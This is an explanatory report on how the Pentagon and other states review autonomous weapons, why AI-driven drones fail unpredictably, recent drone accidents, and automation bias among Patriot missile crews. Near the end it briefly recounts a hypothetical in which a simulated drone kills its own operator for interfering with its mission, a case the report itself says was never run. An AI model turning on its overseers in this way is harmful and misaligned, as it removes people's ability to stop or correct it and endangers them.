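Phalanx falls under the second heading when it defends a crewed ship. The Harpy would need the full review if an American service wanted to buy it, because it is used to attack radars, not for defense, and no operator supervises it.

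The first exemption depends on what counts as a target that an operator has selected. The operator may choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security argues that the Pentagon doesn't say how tightly bounded such a group must be, though the glossary does rule out a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, so "any armoured vehicle" doesn't qualify. In Just Security's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered to find cover. The glossary doesn't settle whether drones that then hunt for single tanks in the area are completing the attack the operator ordered or selecting new targets.

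A weapon that isn't exempt goes through two reviews.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, doctrine and training allow it |
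| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests cover realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards work, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

At the first review, the officials also check that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. All three officials must agree at each review. A working group from the department's policy, legal, testing and other offices advises them. "Fielding" means operational use under any buying procedure, so a service can't avoid the second review by calling a weapon a prototype and using it in war. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding.

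In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A law for the 2026 budget year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must also report any change to the directive within 30 days and, through 2029, report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

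The public learns much less about these reviews. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive came into force, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. By August 2023, an official would say only that the process had started and that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop. The directive explains how to get approval but doesn't state which weapons have received it. Just Security therefore reads too much into the text when it says that a natural reading is that the US military doesn't currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon.

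### A case: new software and a new theatre

Suppose the officials have approved an autonomous drone that searches for mobile air defence radars within a fixed area of desert for up to 30 minutes. A year later, the army wants to use it over farmland in eastern Europe, with new software that also recognises supply trucks.

Under the directive, changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can trigger a new senior review. The drone has changed in at least three of these respects. A change counts only if it is substantial enough to take the weapon outside what the officials approved. This one surely does, because civilians such as farmers often drive trucks but rarely own air defence radars.

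It would be harder to classify a milder update, such as retraining the software on better pictures of the same radars and moving the drone to a different desert. The service that owns the drone makes the first judgment about whether the change is substantial. It may ask the working group for advice, but the directive doesn't require it to. Much depends on the wording of the original approval. If officials approved attacks on "air defence radars in open desert", the army can probably go ahead. If they approved attacks on "enemy military vehicles" without mentioning a place, even the trucks might be covered. Approvals are secret, so outsiders can't tell which kind of wording is usual.

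The directive requires both reviews again for the truck-hunting version, one before formal development and one before fielding. The first is hard to apply to a software update. Formal development starts at a set milestone in a major programme, or after a preliminary design review in a smaller one, and an update to a drone already in service may have neither.

Other duties apply regardless of how the army classifies the update. Testers must check that it hasn't weakened critical safety features, identify any new states the software can enter, and test how the drone behaves in each. Someone must already be monitoring the drone's environment for changes that call for more testing. Lawyers must review the update, and operators must learn which objects the new software misidentifies as trucks.

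The army might want to send the drone early and have an operator mark each target. The drone would then be semi-autonomous in use, but the exemption covers only weapons with no intended autonomous mode, so the army would have to remove that mode or rule it out. Weapons with the same hardware can therefore fall inside or outside the exemption. Just Security describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. A regional commander who wanted to let such a weapon choose its own targets would need specific approval, even if the change only required switching one menu setting.

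The deputy secretary could waive the senior review if the need were urgent. The waiver clause covers the two approvals and the checks that go with them. It doesn't include the testing rules, which are in another part of the directive, so the new software would still need to be tested.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already required human judgment, realistic testing and two rounds of senior approval, but it didn't mention AI. Officials and outsiders disagreed mildly about the importance of the 2023 revision. Horowitz, a defense official, called it "not a major policy change", and the Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), describes the core as unchanged. The Arms Control Association thought the new version was meant to make it easier to bring autonomous weapons into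 service. Human Rights Watch agreed that the revision wasn't radical and considered that a failing, given the ethical, legal and security risks.

The 2023 version is stricter than the earlier one in several places. It adds limits on area to the existing limits on time, defines a specific target group, lists the changes that trigger a new review, and requires monitoring after a weapon enters service. It also loosens or widens some rules. Operator-supervised weapons may now defend uncrewed vehicles without senior review, and they may defend a base from elsewhere on a network. Testing must now provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated rather than "ensure" it, which more accurately reflects what tests can show. Breaking Defense found that advocates and experts mostly welcomed the new version as a clearer guide through the bureaucracy that added no major new limits.

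The old text said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not select new targets if it loses its link. The new text drops that sentence. However, a drone designed to search for a new target after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so under the new text it needs senior review unless another exemption applies. The deletion is therefore easy to misread as permission. It also removes an explicit instruction to designers, which was clearer than a requirement they have to infer from definitions.

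The old exemption for defensive weapons excluded "selecting humans as targets", while the new one covers only "materiel targets". Both versions require the senior review for a weapon that selects people as targets, but neither bans it.

The change to waivers may matter more. In 2012 the deputy secretary could waive the review except for its legal part, and the directive named three officials together as the people who could request a waiver. Now any one of four officials can request one, and the waiver clause no longer makes an exception for legal review. Other parts of the directive and the department's general rules on buying weapons still require legal reviews, so a waiver shouldn't remove that duty, but only the 2012 waiver clause made this explicit.

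### Legal review of new weapons

Lawyers review new weapons separately from the Pentagon's policy reviews. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Australia, China, Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States and Israel are not, but American policy requires legal reviews anyway.

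A reviewer typically asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. The answers rarely change for a rifle after its first review, but for a drone with recognition software, the third answer depends on test results, where troops will use it, and the current version of the software. The directive therefore requires a legal review when a service modifies a weapon as well as when it buys one. This requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, many of which never go to the three senior officials.

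The reviewer judges the weapon in its expected uses, so a favourable review doesn't make any particular attack lawful. A commander must still decide whether each strike would cause excessive civilian harm. The treaty doesn't oblige governments to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them.

### Other countries' rules

Britain's main instrument is JSP 936, a November 2024 defence ministry directive on dependable AI. It covers AI across defence, from office software to weapons, and turns five ethical principles into duties for the people who buy, build and run it. Defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Under a separate 2022 policy, Britain rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide that involvement by setting limits beforehand, so British policy doesn't require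 a human in the loop either.

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, including lawfulness, reliability and governability. Governability resembles the American principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system. The alliance leaves the approval of weapons to its members. Australia, which is not a member, told the UN talks in 2019 that it relies on a "system of control" that runs from law and design through testing and training to the orders for an operation. Under this approach, control does not depend entirely on a single moment of human approval, which is close to the American view.

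At the same talks in 2018, China listed five features of the weapons it considered unacceptable: they are lethal, have no human control at any point during the task, cannot be stopped once they start, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A loitering munition with a working abort command lacks the third feature, so China could build one and still support a ban on weapons with all five. This negotiating position gives little idea of what a Chinese officer must do before launching a drone.

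Russia has told the talks that human control matters, but that each state should decide what form it takes and existing law is sufficient. That position would allow almost any weapon, including the V2U drone. An older table in the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists Russia among the opponents of a pre-emptive ban, along with the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel. Opposition to a treaty is therefore a poor guide to how strictly a government regulates its own forces.

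In 2024, the Israeli military responded to reports about its Lavender system by stating that analysts must independently verify each target against international law and further restrictions in its directives. It hasn't published those directives. The reports described approvals that took twenty seconds, which is hardly enough time to verify a target. Both the statement and the reports could be accurate if units didn't follow the rule.

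The public evidence on Ukraine is mostly about practice in the field, but the Ukrainian government has endorsed a nonbinding, US-sponsored political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Britain, Australia and Israel have endorsed it too. The Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states in November 2024, which did not include China or Russia.

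## Why autonomous drones are hard to predict

An unreliable weapon can still be predictable. If one artillery shell in ten randomly fails to explode, gunners can fire extra shells, and they know that each failure will leave a dud. An autonomous drone may fail much less often and still be harder to plan around, because nobody can foresee all the conditions that will make it fail or what it will do when it fails. It might crash harmlessly, or it might attack a bus instead of the tank it was sent to find.

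Predicting what one drone will do is also different from predicting the average of a fleet. Suppose an army knows from long experience that 2 percent of its drones attack the wrong object. It can expect about 20 wrong attacks from 1,000 launches, and a headquarters may be able to use that number for planning. But a lieutenant about to send a single drone down a village road learns very little from it about what that drone will do. Even the headquarters' forecast assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones and that drones fail independently of one another, neither of which is a safe assumption in war.

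### Where the surprises come from

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the term brittleness for recognition software's loss of accuracy in unfamiliar scenes, which sometimes differ only in ways a person would consider irrelevant. In one of its examples, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In a subtler example, developers train a model on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment improves the European results but can make the model worse in the tropics, even though the training data included tropical scenes. A buyer who asked whether the training data covered the tropics would correctly be told yes, and could wrongly conclude that the model was reliable there.

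Whole aircraft have the same problem. The American company Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. According to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, a person with direct knowledge of the matter said the company had misunderstood how terrain and Russian jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt the drones' flight plans. Anduril says that everyone had trouble with jamming at the time and that a later model fixed the problems.

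Unfamiliar conditions often arise by chance, but an enemy will also create them on purpose. *Drones built to look like birds evaded detection* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that bird-like drones built by the company Ornadyne went undetected at a US Air Force exercise. Disguise can also work against a drone's own recognition software. An army that works out which shapes trigger the enemy's drones can hide those shapes on its real vehicles and put them on decoys. Russia's V2U drones, which apparently track one another by painted markings, might follow anything that carries the same paint. Testers can try only the decoys they think of, and the enemy may invent others.

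Engineers could foresee more of these failures if they knew which features the software relies on. With neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern image recognition, they often don't. Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, thinks software that labels a truck as an enemy vehicle should be able to identify which features led to that label, according to an Undark article republished by Worldcrunch. If those features are size and colour, a person can see that the software ignored the licence plate and the company logo. It is hard to get this information from a neural network. Rowe has also imagined a model that is trained on American data to recognise friendly soldiers, learns that they tend to be tall, and labels short people as enemies. Nobody would find that rule by reading the code, because no programmer wrote it.

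Most recognition networks give the same score if they process the same image twice, so their unpredictability usually isn't due to randomness. But a drone in flight never gets quite the same image twice, and engineers who don't know what the score depends on can't be sure that a slightly different image will get a similar score.

Changing a drone's software can also make earlier experience with the drone obsolete. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside American fighters, crashed shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, quotes the company's president as saying that its standard autopilot has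 flown close to 700,000 sorties. The company's long safety record came from that software, but the YFQ-42A used a new autopilot, designed for hard manoeuvres, which had flown about 43 sorties.

Such changes can be very fast. *Anduril's YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI* (Cranny-Evans, 2026) describes a rival jet that switched from one company's autonomy software to another's in mid-air. Russia appears to change the V2U during the fighting. A Ukrainian specialist cited by Long War Journal said in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 of these drones a day and training their AI in the process. If so, what Ukrainian engineers learn from one wreck may not be true of next month's drones. Even a model that nobody updates can become less accurate as seasons change and armies repaint their vehicles.

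Losing the link to a drone adds uncertainty about who or what is controlling it. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's military rejects German Helsing drones over critical flaw* summarises a Bloomberg report that jamming near the front repeatedly cut off HX-2 strike drones, made by the German firm Helsing, from their operators, and that the drones lacked some of the AI components meant to help them operate on their own. With those components, software could have taken over, but the operators wouldn't have known when in the flight that would happen or what would be in front of the camera, because they don't know where the enemy's jammers are.

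Finally, drones that work well alone can fail when they operate together. In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix the software, another drone boat hit its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, built the boats. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, cites a source who blamed this accident and an earlier one on software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the stalled boat adrift as the other approaches at high speed.

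The number of possible encounters grows much faster than the number of machines. Thirty boats form 435 pairs, and each pair can meet at different speeds and angles and in different states of repair. An armed force can rehearse encounters among its own machines, but not with the enemy's, whose software it has never seen. These unrehearsed encounters are one way a clash could escalate without either side's commanders intending it.

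### What a clean test record proves

Some simple mathematics shows how many tests the Pentagon's "sufficient confidence" might take, depending on the error rate that officials will accept.

Suppose a drone has a probability *p* of making a wrong attack in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of completing *n* trials without a wrong attack is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* such trials, testers conventionally set the upper bound on *p* at the value that would give a run this good only a 5 percent chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

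Three hundred trials without a wrong attack can't rule out an error rate of 1 percent, because a drone with that error rate would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through all 300 without a mistake. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials with no wrong attack, which takes more than four years at 20 trials a day. If one wrong attack occurs, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

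The difference between those error rates matters at the scale of the war in Ukraine. An army that launched 100,000 autonomous drones in a month would make about 1,000 wrong attacks at an error rate of 1 percent, and about 10 at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

The calculation also overstates how much the trials show about the drone's reliability, because it assumes that they are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred flights over one test range in the same dry week in June provide hardly any evidence about how the drone will perform in snow. Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count to zero, though testers can reasonably carry over some of the evidence if they understand what changed. Even if all 43 flights of the new autopilot on the YFQ-42A had gone perfectly, the true crash rate could have been as high as 7 percent.

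Public arguments about drones often rest on small samples, and they usually concern whether a drone hits its target, which is much easier to measure than how often it attacks the wrong thing. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Virtus, a loitering munition from the German start-up Stark, had scored no hits in four strike attempts with British and German forces (DroneXL, 2026). By December, the head of the German armed forces was citing hit probabilities above 90 percent. A weapon that hits 90 percent of the time has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing four times in a row. Either Stark had improved Virtus substantially or the German tests were easier.

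The HX-2's record is similarly uneven. Militarnyi's *WELT*, a summary of reporting by the German newspaper of that name, reports five hits in 14 combat uses, citing a Ukrainian document. Helsing says the drone consistently hit close to 100 percent of its targets in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. It struck 15 of 17 targets when American and British troops tried it under jamming in Lithuania in spring 2026, according to RazomUA's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*.

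Five hits in 14 is compatible with a true hit rate of about 13 to 65 percent, and 15 in 17 with a rate of about 64 to 99 percent. Those ranges barely overlap, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. The conditions, the drone, or both must have differed. The causes listed in the Ukrainian document are fairly mundane: unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets, and touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. Separately, Bloomberg's sources said that only a quarter of the HX-2s in one front-line test launched, because of faulty catapults. These problems have little to do with artificial intelligence, but peacetime trials evidently didn't predict them.

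### Accurate software in a crowded place

Error rates alone are not enough to predict what share of the vehicles flagged by a drone's software will be civilian, because that share also depends on the mix of vehicles in the area. For example, software might detect 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flag 2 percent of civilian ones. In a district with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, it would flag an average of 9.5 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. Roughly two thirds of the flagged vehicles would be civilian, even though the software's maker could truthfully advertise a 95 percent detection rate.

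If the same software searches a convoy of 900 army vehicles and 100 civilian ones, it correctly flags 855 army vehicles and wrongly flags 2 civilian ones. A test range full of old tanks is much more like the convoy than the district, so a drone can do very well in testing and then mostly attack civilians near a town.

Users can raise the score a vehicle needs before the software flags it, which reduces false alarms but makes the software miss more real targets. They can also have a person check each flag, although people often fail to catch a machine's errors. Restricting where the drone searches may be the most effective remedy. If a commander has good reason to believe that only soldiers are driving in an area, the software should encounter few civilian vehicles that it could mistake for targets.

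### One flaw in every drone

Drones running the same program make the same mistake when they receive the same input, whereas soldiers in a platoon tend to make different mistakes. Commanders therefore have less reason to expect individual errors to average out across a large group of drones.

Imagine two fleets of 100 drones, each with an average failure rate of 1 percent. In the first, drones fail independently. A typical mission loses one drone or none, and the chance of losing more than five is below one in a thousand, so a commander can plan for the losses by sending a few spare drones. In the second, every drone has the same hidden flaw, which some unusual condition triggers on one mission in a hundred. All 100 drones fail on that mission, and none fail on the others. Sending spares doesn't help, because they have the same flaw.

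A shared flaw can also lead engineers to overestimate how much they have tested. If they fly 100 identical drones on the same afternoon in the same weather, they have run only one trial for any flaw that depends on the weather.

In May 2025, US Navy drone boats failed together during a launch of 30 that relied on Anduril's autonomy software, Lattice. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at over a dozen. Stopping is sensible for one malfunctioning boat in open water, but with many drifting at once, they became a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews spent the night towing them in and finished at nine in the morning. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report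 that unless someone corrected the configuration immediately, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life".

The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril replied that several boats needed a tow because of a software fault, that engineers fixed it before testing resumed, and that large exercises are the right place for such faults to appear. That last point is fair, but it also implies that the fault hadn't appeared in any earlier, smaller tests.

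Civilian fleets can fail on a large scale too. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Mejias and Roberts, 2026) covers a show over Sydney harbour in which a swarm of about a thousand drones went badly wrong. Armed forces must also worry about enemies, because a camouflage pattern that fools one drone will probably fool every drone with the same software. Buying from several suppliers would make the flaws more varied, but a mixed fleet also has more ways for communication between its parts to go wrong. The July collision involved boats from two companies and software from others.

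### What self-driving cars revealed

Armed forces seldom publish how their weapons fail. The engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot Mary Cummings therefore looked at machines whose makers have to report crashes. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, uses an analysis of reports to the American road safety regulator, mostly from San Francisco, and sorts the crashes of 2023 into four types:

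| Type of crash | Share | Did designers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes for something that isn't there and another vehicle hits it from behind | 50% | No |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | No |
| Missed detection, for example of a pole or a gate | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake: the car detects its surroundings correctly but chooses a bad manoeuvre | 7% | Yes |

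The two types that designers had anticipated account for 17 percent of the crashes. The other 83 percent were of types that emerged only on real roads. This is Cummings's main argument for testing weapons physically as well as in simulation. A simulator can run a drone through millions of attacks, but only in situations that somebody thought to program.

A crash in San Francisco in late 2023 shows how several failures can combine. A human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car operated by the company Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked hard but still hit her, and she ended up underneath it. It had no sensors that could detect anything there, so it moved to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Cummings adds that the car had predicted the collision at least seven seconds beforehand, yet had sped up as it approached. Each part might have looked reasonable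 in isolation. Pulling over after a collision is usually good behaviour, but a human driver who had just hit someone would probably have wondered where she was.

The figures are shares of crashes, not crash rates, so they don't measure how dangerous the cars are. The largest category is also an inference, because a car hit from behind may have braked for a phantom obstacle or for something real that the report doesn't mention. Even with human drivers, about 30 percent of crashes are rear-end collisions. The finding that many failures were of types nobody expected is more reliable than the exact percentages.

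Weapons differ from cars in ways that mostly make them harder to predict. An enemy may try to deceive a weapon, whereas no one in San Francisco was painting fake lane markings to kill a car's passengers. When a car detects something that isn't there, it brakes, but a weapon might attack. Cars also gain experience on the same streets every day, while an army may have to use its drones in a country where it has never tested them. Cummings is most worried about putting generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, into weapons, because it can produce different outputs from the same input. Some of her evidence for its weak reasoning comes from GPT-4 and is badly out of date, but better reasoning wouldn't by itself make the outputs repeatable. She wants governments to pay for physical test ranges and agree on test protocols. She doesn't want a ban, because the same techniques run household devices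 and aircraft route planners.

### Accidents and failed trials in 2025 and 2026

In the best-documented accident, on 23 June 2025, support boats were towing the US Navy's drone boats out of a Californian harbour for a test when one drone boat suddenly accelerated, overturned the boat towing it and threw the captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but didn't answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

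Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock on the boat's autonomy mode. In that mode, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, but the boat was tied to a towboat. It sped away, pulled against the rope, and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. Then it turned back towards the captain in the water, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered his vessel between them, and a third boat picked up the man, who was not seriously hurt. The episode took about three minutes.

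"Operator error" accurately describes the first few seconds. But a single wrong message could remove the lock, the 80-metre distance rule made no allowance for a tow rope, and the captain could not take control. The remedies were changes to the boats, which gained a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of the current mode. The 80-metre rule is the most instructive part because it was a safety feature that probably worked exactly as its programmers intended.

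Other incidents have a clearer cause, or none that has been made public. The Jerusalem Post adds some detail on two of the Virtus misses, both at a British army exercise in Kenya.

| Date | Incident | Reported cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A Ghost X drone spins and crash-lands near soldiers in Germany | Mechanical: a rotor problem | Reuters |
| May 2025 | Drone boats idle during a US Navy launch | Software | Chomsky |
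| June 2025 | A drone boat capsizes its towboat | Operator error, made worse by the design of the controls and software | Isegoria |
| July 2025 | One drone boat runs into another | Software and human error | Dawn |
| Reported October 2025 | Virtus misses twice in Kenya, and one drone catches fire on impact | A battery fault caused the fire; no public cause for the misses | The Jerusalem Post |
| November 2025 | Two Altius drones crash in US Air Force tests in Florida | No public cause | Reuters |
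| April 2026 | A YFQ-42A crashes after takeoff | Software | General Atomics |

These incidents were failures of flying, steering and communicating, which are easier tasks to specify than telling an enemy truck from a farmer's. None involved a machine choosing the wrong target. The managers of the programme that bought the drone boats weren't yet comfortable arming them.

The listed incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Anduril calls its crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests, and says its engineers run thousands of tests a year. Reuters couldn't establish how many Altius test flights had failed. A company that tests its drones under difficult conditions will crash more of them than one that stages easy demonstrations, so a low number of reported crashes may mean the testing was too easy.

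Evidence from combat is worse, because outsiders can rarely tell a malfunction from an outcome that the users were willing to accept. CSIS writes that Russia has kept deploying and modifying the V2U drone despite civilian casualties. The wreckage might look the same whether the drone's software mistook civilians for soldiers or its users had set a low threshold for attack and expected such deaths.

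In 2023 the US Air Force's head of AI test and operations appeared to describe a simulation in which a drone killed its own operator for interfering with its mission. He soon explained that it was a thought experiment and that nobody had run the simulation, as Worldcrunch recounts, but he still called the outcome plausible. The towboat accident is better evidence of how a machine can endanger its own side. It involved a distance rule and a rope, and required no further conflict between the machine's goals and its operator's orders.

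### Compared with what?

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that soldiers are unpredictable too. Frightened or exhausted soldiers shoot at the wrong vehicle. Some disobey orders, and some commit crimes out of anger, which a drone would not do. No army requires a soldier to pass 30,000 trials without error before going into combat. If a drone attacks the wrong object half as often as soldiers do in the same situation, more people would die if armies insisted on using soldiers.

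This argument is a good reason to compare the error rates of soldiers and drones, but it doesn't establish which is lower. Someone would have to measure both in the same conditions, and armed forces publish little about either. Armies also have centuries of experience with how fatigue and panic make soldiers fail, and next year's recruits will resemble this year's, while next year's software may be completely different. A soldier can be questioned after a strange decision, even if the answer is imperfect. One soldier's confusion is also usually limited to that soldier, while drones running the same software can all make the same mistake.

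The case for the machine is much stronger where the task is narrow and the surroundings are simple. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who want special rules for weapons that use modern AI, accept that older ones such as the radar-hunting Harpy behave predictably because their tracking functions are simple. Phalanx needs to recognise fast objects on a collision course, and over open sea very few harmless objects fit that description and could set off a false alarm. Testers can cover a large share of the conditions such a weapon will meet, so their trials are a better guide to how it will perform in war.

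Designers can narrow other tasks so that the software has less to work out. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and hit a target by itself but relied on a map that people had drawn. One success is almost no evidence of the error rate, but the approach is sensible. Its weakness is that the map can become outdated, and an enemy who learns that drones attack only in certain fields can move vehicles out of them or leave decoys there.

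## Why a supervising operator can miss a machine's error

The usual safeguard against a weapon's mistakes is a person who watches it and can stop it. Engineers automate a task because a machine seems to do it better than people, yet they then ask a person to notice the machine's errors. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Army's Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) concludes that people are "very poor" at this kind of supervision.

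### How supervision breaks down

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It differs from trust, since an operator should usually accept the advice of a machine that is right 999 times in 1,000. The bias begins when the operator relies on the machine more than its record justifies. An operator can move from trust to bias without noticing, because someone who approves everything unread will also be right 999 times in 1,000 and will get no warning before the machine makes an error.

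Long quiet periods make a supervising operator more likely to miss a machine's error. After the Patriot shootings of 2003, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence base, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Operators who rarely do a task by hand also lose the ability to judge whether the machine is doing it well. The Army admitted in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

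The screen can also hide how uncertain a classification is. A Patriot control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. An icon shows the category the computer assigned, but unless designers add more information, it doesn't show how narrowly the object qualified or what else it might be.

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. People are especially prone to it after they have seen a machine fail, even if the machine is usually reliable. If software flags two civilian vehicles for every military one, as in the crowded district described earlier, its operators would soon learn to dismiss its alerts, including the correct ones.

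### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. The Army therefore first advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it anyway against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because people were too slow to manage those engagements by hand, and the Army was very pleased with it. The Army then cut crews' training and put less experienced people at the controls. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about this kind of reliance on automation, but it had no effect.

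In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, the Tornado's flight path as it began to descend matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft are meant to answer, but got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both men aboard the Tornado, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

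The British board found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A second, unencrypted code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew spoke to headquarters through a neighbouring unit's radio and couldn't see the wider airspace picture.

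US Central Command's investigators blamed the aircraft's failure to identify itself, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They found that the crew that shot it down had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent.

The British board says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army study of how people and the system worked together, says they had less than 10 seconds. They may be counting from different moments, perhaps the first radar track and the alarm. The British board thought waiting would have helped, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

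Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. This arrangement was in place on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18s passed near Karbala on their way back to their aircraft carrier. According to Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the jet's path a missile track. A second battery then made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two missiles launched, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

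Hawley describes the last step differently. In his account, electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for a missile and found White's jet. If Hawley is right, nobody on the ground consciously decided to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley considers hindsight, but Central Command disciplined nobody.

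Both accounts suggest that adding human checkers may not make a weapon safer. Two batteries and a command centre agreed, but their reports weren't independent, because they all relied on the same kind of equipment and each had reason to believe the others.

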